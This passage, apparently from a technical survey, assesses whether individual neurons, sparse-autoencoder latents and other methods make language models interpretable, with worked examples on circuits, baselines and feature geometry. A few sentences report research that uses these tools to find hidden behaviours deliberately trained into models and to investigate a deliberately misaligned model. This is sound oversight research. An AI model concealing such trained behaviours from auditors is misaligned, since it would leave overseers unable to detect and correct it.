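This standard is more lenient than the 2023 ones because a reader has to find one main job for the neuron but doesn't have to predict its activations on new text. The reader also decides what counts as one job. When Cammarata examined some sets of neurons more closely and considered only their strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is weaker still, because a neuron with several related jobs would meet it. He cautions that the samples were small and that a single score is not very important. He cut the number from an earlier draft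 but restored it because reviewers felt unanchored without one.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and an unrelated thing when it is negative counts as two successes, but it would be a failure in a count of neurons. Counting poles makes sense because the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream. But if 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, then both poles have one main function in only 81% of neurons.

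As with BERT, this kind of audit needs a comparison with random directions. Running it on random combinations of Qwen3-32B's neurons would show how much of the 90% is due to the neurons themselves. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the figure.

The InceptionV1 result includes a better comparison. Cammarata retrained both the original architecture and the improved one, and the deep layers of the original still came out messy. The same person found one version readable and the other not, which a lenient standard of readability can't easily explain. But the result depends on the architecture, and it comes from an image-recognition network.

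However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a worse basis for explanation than principal components in another image network, AlexNet, from 2012. Principal components are the directions along which a network's activations vary most, and explanations based on them reflected AlexNet's function more completely and were easier for people to understand. AlexNet lacks the later improvements that Cammarata credits for readable neurons, so both findings could be correct. Together they suggest that whether neurons are a good unit of explanation depends on the network's architecture.

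Cammarata attributes the change since 2023 to better tools and more modern models. If the tools made the difference, the neurons of GPT-2 XL were readable all along, but if the models did, a future architecture could make neurons hard to read again. The standard of success also changed during this time. Researchers could separate the effects of these three changes by applying today's tools to GPT-2 XL and scoring the descriptions exactly as Bills and colleagues did.

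### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons account for one behaviour, which doesn't require knowing what any of them means. They gave Llama-3.1-8B phrases such as "The parents", where the correct next word is "are", and "The parent", where it is "is". In harder versions another noun comes before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Their measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

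Using 300 pairs of phrases, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to m and selected the most important neurons as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by setting neurons to their average activations:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

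Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is held at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing it should remove the behaviour. If m is 5 for the whole model, 0 with no neurons, 4.8 with only the circuit and 0.3 without the circuit, then the faithfulness is 0.96 and the completeness is 0.06.

About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Reaching those scores with features learned by sparse autoencoders takes about the same number of features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models also supported the result.

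Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues attributed this partly to how neurons were defined. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, a list of 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of its hidden units. One neuron can affect all 4,096 numbers, so even a simple contribution looks complicated in that form. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

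The method of estimating contributions explained the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope of m over several steps as a neuron's activation moves from its value on one phrase to its value on the other. This can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead held the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given input, which makes the remaining calculation linear, and estimated

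contribution = change in the neuron's activation × slope of m

The simplified calculation takes one backward pass through the network instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. They used the simplified calculation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

Two hundred neurons don't explain everything the model does with "The parents". The measure compares "are" with "is", so anything that favours both forms equally, such as a prediction that a verb comes next, cancels out. The attention layers also stay active during the test, and the circuit of neurons doesn't explain how those layers carry information from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb.

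A second task also tested what neurons represent. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represented such intermediate steps, including the step from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. Such a circuit is closer to an algorithm than a list of important neurons is.

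### How many neurons a model needs for each token

Tigges and colleagues set out in advance which results could have shown neurons to be a poor unit of analysis. Single neurons might have had no identifiable role, or might have responded strongly to too wide a range of inputs to describe briefly. Or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when a neuron would activate, and how strongly. The ablation test addresses a related worry, that the strong activations people can describe might not be the ones that matter.

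When the researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, the loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. The effect looks larger when it is converted into training computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the 0.05 power of the computation used in training. By that rule, a 2.9% higher loss would correspond to training with about 56% as much computation. The rule comes from much older models and is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute more than the 2.9% increase implies.

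An average over all tokens can also hide damage to particular abilities. To restore the model's reasoning, Tigges and colleagues used "double-negative" activations, for which the gate and up sums are both negative. Swish turns any negative gate sum into a number between −0.28 and 0, so these activations tend to be weak, and a cutoff based on strength tends to remove them. In OLMo-7B, the neuron for "again" had its clearest meaning when both sums were negative.

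inneratom-ai raised a further problem with the 92.2%. The test left the shared expert untouched, and once its neurons count too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. But the original rule was also inefficient, since it kept every neuron in the shared expert however weakly it activated. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. So the correction is real, but the model still uses its neurons sparsely.

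The larger disagreement is about what happens as models grow. inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% limit to 17 ordinary ("dense") models and six mixture-of-experts models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models got larger, but the number of neurons needed rose.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
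|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls by less than half while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The number needed rises partly because there are more layers, but the number needed per layer also increases, from about 780 to about 4,600. Accounting for one token would mean reading descriptions of about 286,000 neurons, or 5.7 million words at 20 words per description.

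The test may exaggerate this growth. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase and a stricter limit. Setting thousands of weak activations to zero also removes their average effect, which Arora and colleagues' ablation method would have preserved. It would be useful to repeat the measurement with a fixed absolute rise in loss and with weak activations set to their averages instead of zero.

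Individual neurons can also be readable even as the number of neurons grows. If language models develop like Cammarata's image networks, whose car neurons became more specific with size, a larger model will use more neurons for a given text, and each will have a narrower meaning. The number of neurons needed also depends on what is being explained. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 because they asked why a model preferred "are" to "is", while inneratom-ai's test preserves the model's predictions as a whole, including the probabilities of other words.

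In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron can look more selective than it is because the router limits which tokens it receives. If a router sent an expert only French text, a neuron that detected nouns in any language would look like a detector of French nouns. inneratom-ai tested for this in two models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai has left that check for later.

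### What 95% accuracy leaves out

In Tigges and colleagues' detection test, the judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy would mean much less on ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 activating passages, but also 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would actually activate the neuron.

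A harder and more informative test would use passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron. For a neuron that detects the *Titanic*, these could be passages about other ocean liners. A judge who knows only that the neuron has something to do with ships would be good at telling the activating passages from random text but bad at telling them from passages about other liners.

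The same method must also be tested when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis made so many comparisons. If an analysis tests 50,000 small regions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about 50 will appear to respond.

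Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For neuron descriptions, one alternative is that random directions would do as well as neurons. Tigges and colleagues ran random-direction baselines when analyzing what neurons compute, but the 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which does not test this alternative.

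The result of their simulation test, in which the judge estimated activations token by token, has the form

share recovered = (loss with the neuron ablated − loss with simulated activations) / (largest reduction in loss that could be achieved)

and applies to strong activations. The 73% is therefore a share of what was recoverable, which can be less than the total damage. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation could recover 0.008 of that, then recovering 73% would mean recovering 0.0058, or 58% of all the damage. Even so, to recover that much, a description has to capture something that the model uses. This makes it stronger evidence than the 95%.

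The results of both tests also depend on which texts are used. testingthewaters argues that interpretability is meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so success on strange text matters more than success on familiar text. Besides gibberish and jailbreaks, testingthewaters suggests testing on system prompts and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character, which may have been given extra emphasis late in training.

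### Contributions across layers

Shone and Dunlap avoid some of these problems by describing what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. This output vector is fixed, so its description doesn't depend on a choice of texts in the same way. But their rate of 1% or less doesn't measure whether anyone can predict when a neuron will add its vector.

Their approach is useful only if a vector means much the same thing in whichever later layer reads it. Earlier research had suggested that it might not, because representations seemed to change from one layer to the next. If each layer represented concepts differently, a vector that stood for "France" in layer 10 could mean something else in layer 20, and researchers couldn't directly compare neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept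 roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This is plausible because all of a transformer's layers share one residual stream, so it helps if a given direction has the same meaning in every layer. Even if each direction does keep its meaning, the model's representation of a text as a whole could still change between layers. For example, the stream could contain mostly information about spelling in one layer and mostly information about meaning in another.

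Shone and Dunlap's finding that a model can recall a fact through several readable paths also helps to explain why the neurons that Huang and colleagues tested had so little effect. If other paths remain, switching off a single neuron will often do little, and a correct description of that neuron will appear to fail a causal test. Finding one readable path to a fact therefore doesn't rule out others.

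In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and readings of their output vectors. Without further training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

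This is good evidence that some descriptions are accurate, because a wrong description would have led the agent to a useless neuron. It is weaker evidence about typical neurons, since an agent that can choose from hundreds of thousands needs only a few with accurate descriptions.

### From readable neurons to an understood network

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. A later summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, gives the objections in more detail. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that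 the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Potts objected that the work does not make the underlying problems any easier.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Evidence for readable neurons also comes from Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce and Stanford, and from Shone and Dunlap, who did their research at Anthropic.

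Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be correct, because they measure different things. There is no agreed unit for measuring a network's "inner workings", but they must include how neurons work together. Any neuron in Qwen3-32B can influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, so there are about 1.3 trillion pairs in which one neuron can influence the other. Most of these influences are probably negligible, but 3.3 million descriptions of what individual neurons do don't show which influences matter.

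Small errors also add up. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each description is right about its neuron 95% of the time, all 20 will be right at once only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Parallel paths could make some of these errors harmless, as they apparently do for facts. Testing one neuron at a time can't show how the errors combine. A more direct test would replace many neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains.

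Cammarata accepts part of the criticism. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far, that the findings were limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

A network's weights can matter even when every neuron is perfectly readable. For example, if we change the output of the network that computes exclusive or by counting from h₁ − 2h₂ to h₁ − h₂, both neurons keep the same descriptions, but the network now computes ordinary "or", which is true when at least one input is 1.

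## Whether learned features are better units than neurons

The neurons of a layer are only one set of axes for describing its activations. While most researchers believed that neurons typically responded to many unrelated things, many looked for better axes. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large collection of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's features, which requires the network to store features as directions and the SAE to find the right ones.

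### Features as directions

The idea is older than transformers. In some early systems that turned words into vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah's July 2024 note on the subject divides it into two claims, which Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes before testing them:

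- Composition as addition: a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: if a feature is stronger, or the network has more evidence for it, its vector is longer but points the same way.

Together they say that an activation x has the form

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. If f₁ stands for French and f₂ for law, a French text with a slight legal flavour might be f₁ + 0.2f₂. Most of the strengths are zero on any one text. The task of an SAE is to work out both the directions and the strengths from a large sample of activations.

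### How a sparse autoencoder works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). Each entry of z is called a latent.
2. A sparsity penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m), charges the SAE for every latent that is above zero.
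3. A decoder gives each latent a direction d and adds them up to reconstruct the activation: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec.
4. The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus the penalty, averaged over many activations. Gradient descent lowers it by adjusting the encoder and the decoder together.

The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Training also has to fix the length of the directions, because otherwise doubling every d and halving every z would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer designs have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide. The encoder and decoder of each SAE together have about 340 million weights.

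Suppose a layer has only two neurons. French text adds (0.8, 0.6) to their activations and legal text adds (0, 1), so neuron 2 responds to both. An SAE with two latents can separate them:

z_French = ReLU(1.25x₁)

z_law = ReLU(x₂ − 0.75x₁)

For a French text the latents are 1 and 0, and for a legal text they are 0 and 1. The second latent is neuron 2's activation minus the part due to French. The decoder multiplies the first latent by (0.8, 0.6) and the second by (0, 1), then adds the results, which returns the original activations exactly.

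But two latents that merely copied the two neurons would also return them exactly. Only the penalty distinguishes the two solutions:

| Text | Activations | Sum of latents that copy the neurons | Sum of latents for French and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Legal | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| French and legal | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 2 |

The solution with French and law as its features never has a higher loss and usually has a lower one, so gradient descent tends to find it. This works because the example was built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, with features that often occur alone.

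### What happens when the dictionary grows

Adding a third latent to the SAE in this example changes which solution has the lowest penalty. The activations for French legal text, (0.8, 1.6), have a length of 1.79. A latent that points in exactly that direction can reconstruct them with a penalty of 1.79, while the French and law latents together have a penalty of 2. The SAE will therefore give French law its own latent and switch the other two off for that text, even though the network still stores only two features.

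In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. In a related fault, feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose the network has a direction for law and another, at right angles to it, for the *Code civil*, France's civil code. Every passage about the code is also about law, so its activation is the sum of the two directions. Two separate latents would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, but one latent along the sum adds only 1.41. The SAE with the lower penalty has a "law" latent that responds to legal text except when the text is about the *Code civil*. Anyone using it to detect legal text would miss those passages, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the code as law.

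A neuron can't split in this way, because the number of neurons is part of the network, while a researcher chooses the number of latents. This choice matters because no size is clearly right, and Olah's note gives a reason to think that even very large dictionaries are too small. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in one of its Claude models, including features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But the model also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners, and there must be at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, most of them extremely rare, and compares them to dark matter.

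If he is right, some of the narrower latents in a bigger dictionary are real features that were missing before, and others are splits that only reduce the sparsity penalty. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether later layers do anything with "French law" that their responses to "French" and "law" don't already predict.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.85 on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 latents active at a time, leaving 15% of the variance unexplained. The penalty causes some of the error. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so an SAE with λ = 0.1 would give a strength of 0.95. The rest of the error is a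 more serious problem, because later layers receive the whole activation and may use whatever the SAE missed. An account in terms of latents therefore needs an extra term for what is missing, unlike an account in terms of neurons, whose activations completely determine the MLP's output.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each of four kinds of SAE 3,200 latents, one per direction, and set them to use about 20 at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of those three closely matched only three directions. The fourth SAE, TopK, which uses the same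 number of latents for each activation, found 99.9% of the directions.

TopK succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other three must have converged on a wrong solution that reconstructed the activations fairly well. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, the share TopK found fell to 43%, and the others found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common features. Unlike features in real text, the features in this experiment occurred independently of one another.

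### Random directions and random networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test there. They compared normal SAEs with three versions in which some weights were fixed at their random starting values or kept close to them. One version kept the decoder's directions random, and another kept the encoder's weights random. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at least 0.8. The table shows explained variance for one SAE design and scores on an editing test for another. The editing test measures, for example, whether changing latents can change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without also changing its answer for the language Parisians speak.

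| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A language model could also describe the soft-frozen latents almost as well as the fully trained ones. Using its descriptions, a judge picked out activating passages with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen latents and 90% for the fully trained ones.

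Soft-frozen directions can still contain a great deal that training put there. A direction that has moved as far as allowed is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a unit vector at right angles to that start. If training makes the second part a real feature, the direction's cosine similarity to that feature is 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with truly random parts do clearly worse on both measures in the table, but much better than one would expect if high scores required the right directions. On a test of whether a single latent can identify a topic or a sentiment, the SAE with a random decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate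 SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model, the model before training, and two versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. One of those two versions kept its original word vectors. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time.

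A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score each description, the model used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. The overlap in the largest model resembles the result of the dead salmon experiment, and defenders of SAEs discussed that comparison online in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update …*.

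Their main reply was that the random networks produced the easiest kind of latent to describe, one that responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues' own examples fit this. In a fully randomised network, a latent in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. An untrained transformer can easily support such a latent because each token starts with its own vector, and random weights transform that vector in much the same way every time, so the word remains identifiable. "Responds to 'Stark'" therefore correctly describes a response that is real, unlike the salmon's emotions, but that training did not produce.

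The defenders also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. An SAE trained on a one-layer model with random weights had found many features that responded to a single word. It had also found features that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these.

Heap and colleagues' paper contains good evidence for this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. They accept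 that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, and say only that average description scores don't prove it. The same caution applies to descriptions of neurons, since some neurons also respond to a single word.

The evidence gives no general reason to prefer SAE latents to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons need about as many units as circuits made of latents, and neurons exist in the network whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Latents could still be better where features are in superposition, as they may be in the residual stream.

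### Circles and magnitudes

SAEs could also fail because features aren't directions. The best-known case comes from Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, day k is at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

This single feature has two dimensions, but Olah argues that it is compatible with his two claims. Each day is still a direction, and a stronger signal for Tuesday can be a longer vector in Tuesday's direction. Weighted sums can also identify the day, since Tuesday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself but only 0.62 with Monday's or Wednesday's. For Olah, the important question is whether representations add and scale, and most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions.

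However, the circle limits what the network can add. The vectors for Monday and Wednesday sum to 1.25 times the vector for Tuesday, so a network that stored both days at the same position would appear to have stored Tuesday. An SAE is also an awkward way to describe a circle. Seven latents, one for each day, would reconstruct it perfectly, but the list of latents would not show that Tuesday comes after Monday. If midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, as Olah suggests it might, larger dictionaries could divide the circle into smaller and smaller pieces without ever reaching the right number.

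Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample to the second claim. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one item at a time. The networks learned to mark an item's position by the size of its vector. One can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 along a single line in a similar way, as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. To read the 7, one must first remove the 3, so Hewitt describes these representations as onion-like. No direction means "the second digit is 7", because the digits all lie along the same line and differ only in size. But these networks are quite unlike a large language model, and Hewitt wanted a counterexample closer to practice.

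### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt found a steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One of the tasks was to write responses with negative sentiment. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of a feature, adding more of the vector should have produced more of the same effect. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third.

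A transformer has the means to do this. Suppose s is the amount of v in the residual stream, and three ReLU neurons in a later layer together compute

ReLU(s − 1) − 2ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

The result is zero when s is below 1, rises to 1 when s is 2, and is zero again when s is above 3. A group of neurons like this can detect a particular range of strengths, and four such groups could each start a different behaviour.

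One objection is that the model may never produce anything like Hewitt's vectors when it reads ordinary text. Gradient descent adjusted them until they had the desired effects, and a vector with thousands of entries can be adjusted in many ways. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as SAE directions or the difference between two average activations, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and unnatural vectors needs to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

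Without settling the definition, one could measure whether v occurs in the model's normal activations at several of the four strengths, and whether the behaviour changes accordingly. If so, the network itself uses strength as a code. If v never occurs that way, the experiment shows what a model does with unusual inputs, which still matters to anyone who wants to control a model by steering it. In the second experiment, a third behaviour alone would not refute composition as addition, because a network can store two features by addition and then compute something new when both are present, as the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) does. The disappearance of the first two behaviours is harder to explain that way.

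Hewitt accepts that some features may be linear but objects to relying on linearity in general. The result also affects neuron-based methods, because a neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream at varying strength. In principle, that vector could have different effects at low and high strength.

### When the features do not add up to the activation

Even if every feature is a direction that later layers can read with a weighted sum, the activation need not be the sum of all the features. Suppose a model represents foods by their properties, and represents a lemon as 0.8 times "sour" plus 0.6 times "yellow", where the two properties are at right angles. Some later neurons store facts about lemons, such as their use against scurvy, and read the direction (0.8, 0.6). Others respond to sourness in general and read only the "sour" component.

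For a lemon, the three readings are 1 for lemon, 0.8 for sour and 0.6 for yellow. All three are correct, and the model uses them all. But adding up the three directions in those amounts gives twice the activation, because the lemon direction is already made of sour and yellow. An SAE has to reconstruct the activation once, so it can't report all three readings. The penalty is 1 for using lemon and 1.4 for using sour and yellow, so it favours lemon. With a thousand foods and fifty properties, a dictionary of foods would make the neurons that deal with sourness seem to have separate connections to lemons, vinegar, grapefruit and hundreds of other things. A dictionary of properties would instead make the simple rule about lemons and scurvy seem to depend on fifty properties at once.

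One objection is that the properties are the real units, because they can vary independently and this model can represent a lemon only as a combination of them. But some neurons respond to exactly that combination, and those neurons are hard to understand from a description that lists only properties. The disagreement is about whether a unit is whatever can vary on its own or whatever later parts of the network use. If it is the second, different parts of the same network may have to be described in different units, in which case neither neurons nor a single dictionary will suit all of them.

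### Reading activations without a learned dictionary

Two methods from Anthropic do not require learning a dictionary. One, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), describes activations in ordinary text. It trains two copies of a language model. The first copy receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short passages about it. The second, which keeps only the earlier layers, reads those passages and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy for text that makes the reconstruction accurate.

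This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This initial training was enough to explain 30 to 40% of the variance, and further training raised that to 60 to 80%. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French. This made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

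The descriptions can reveal what a model has not yet written. After Claude Opus 4.6 finished the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to the new rhyme. In another test, AI agents investigated why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. With these descriptions, they could find the cause even without the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

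But the descriptions also contain many false statements. A description of a passage about Korean history might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but it is difficult to tell whether a claim about what the model is doing with the text reflects something in the activation or is a plausible guess by the model that wrote the description.

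The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from July 2026, is much simpler. Shone and Dunlap used it to read what neurons contribute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines its averaged Jacobian, J, over a thousand texts, from the activation h in layer ℓ to the last layer's activations at the same token and at later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The method has one direction for each token, so its labels are fixed in advance and no SAE has to learn them.

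Only a small part of an activation, never more than 10% of its variance, lies along a few of these directions, but that part is surprisingly influential. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then tried to replace that item with another. They split each item's representation into the part that the J-lens captures, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, even though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size. In commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one commentator also replicated some of the findings on an open model.

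The J-lens is built from effects on words, so it should find what a model can put into words. It can miss information that the model uses without naming it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. The word appeared when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. The lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token, such as "prompt injection", which it shows as two separate words.

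Both methods describe a model's state at one point, not the steps that led to it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes extending the first method so that the text explains what happens between two layers, but this is still being developed. In one J-lens experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The readout showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. This is good evidence that the model squared 3 before subtracting 2, but it doesn't show which neurons and weights turned the nine into a seven.

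## Why a single parameter means little on its own

Some of the weights in Sonnet 4.5 turned the nine into a seven. Anthropic could print out any of them, but we would learn almost nothing from a number such as 0.013, partly because the model could work just as well with a different number in its place. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) calls a change to a network's parameters a symmetry if the output stays the same for every input. When a symmetry can give a weight almost any value, we can't tell what the weight does from its value alone.

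### Reordering and rescaling neurons

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because the next layer adds up their contributions and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten hidden neurons can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and the network behaves identically in all of them. For one layer of Qwen3-8B, with 12,288 neurons, the number of orders has about 45,000 digits. A neuron's position in the layer is therefore meaningless, but reordering preserves all its connections, so a description of what the neuron does remains true.

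The scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the symmetry as

(w, b, v) → (αw, αb, v/α), for any α > 0

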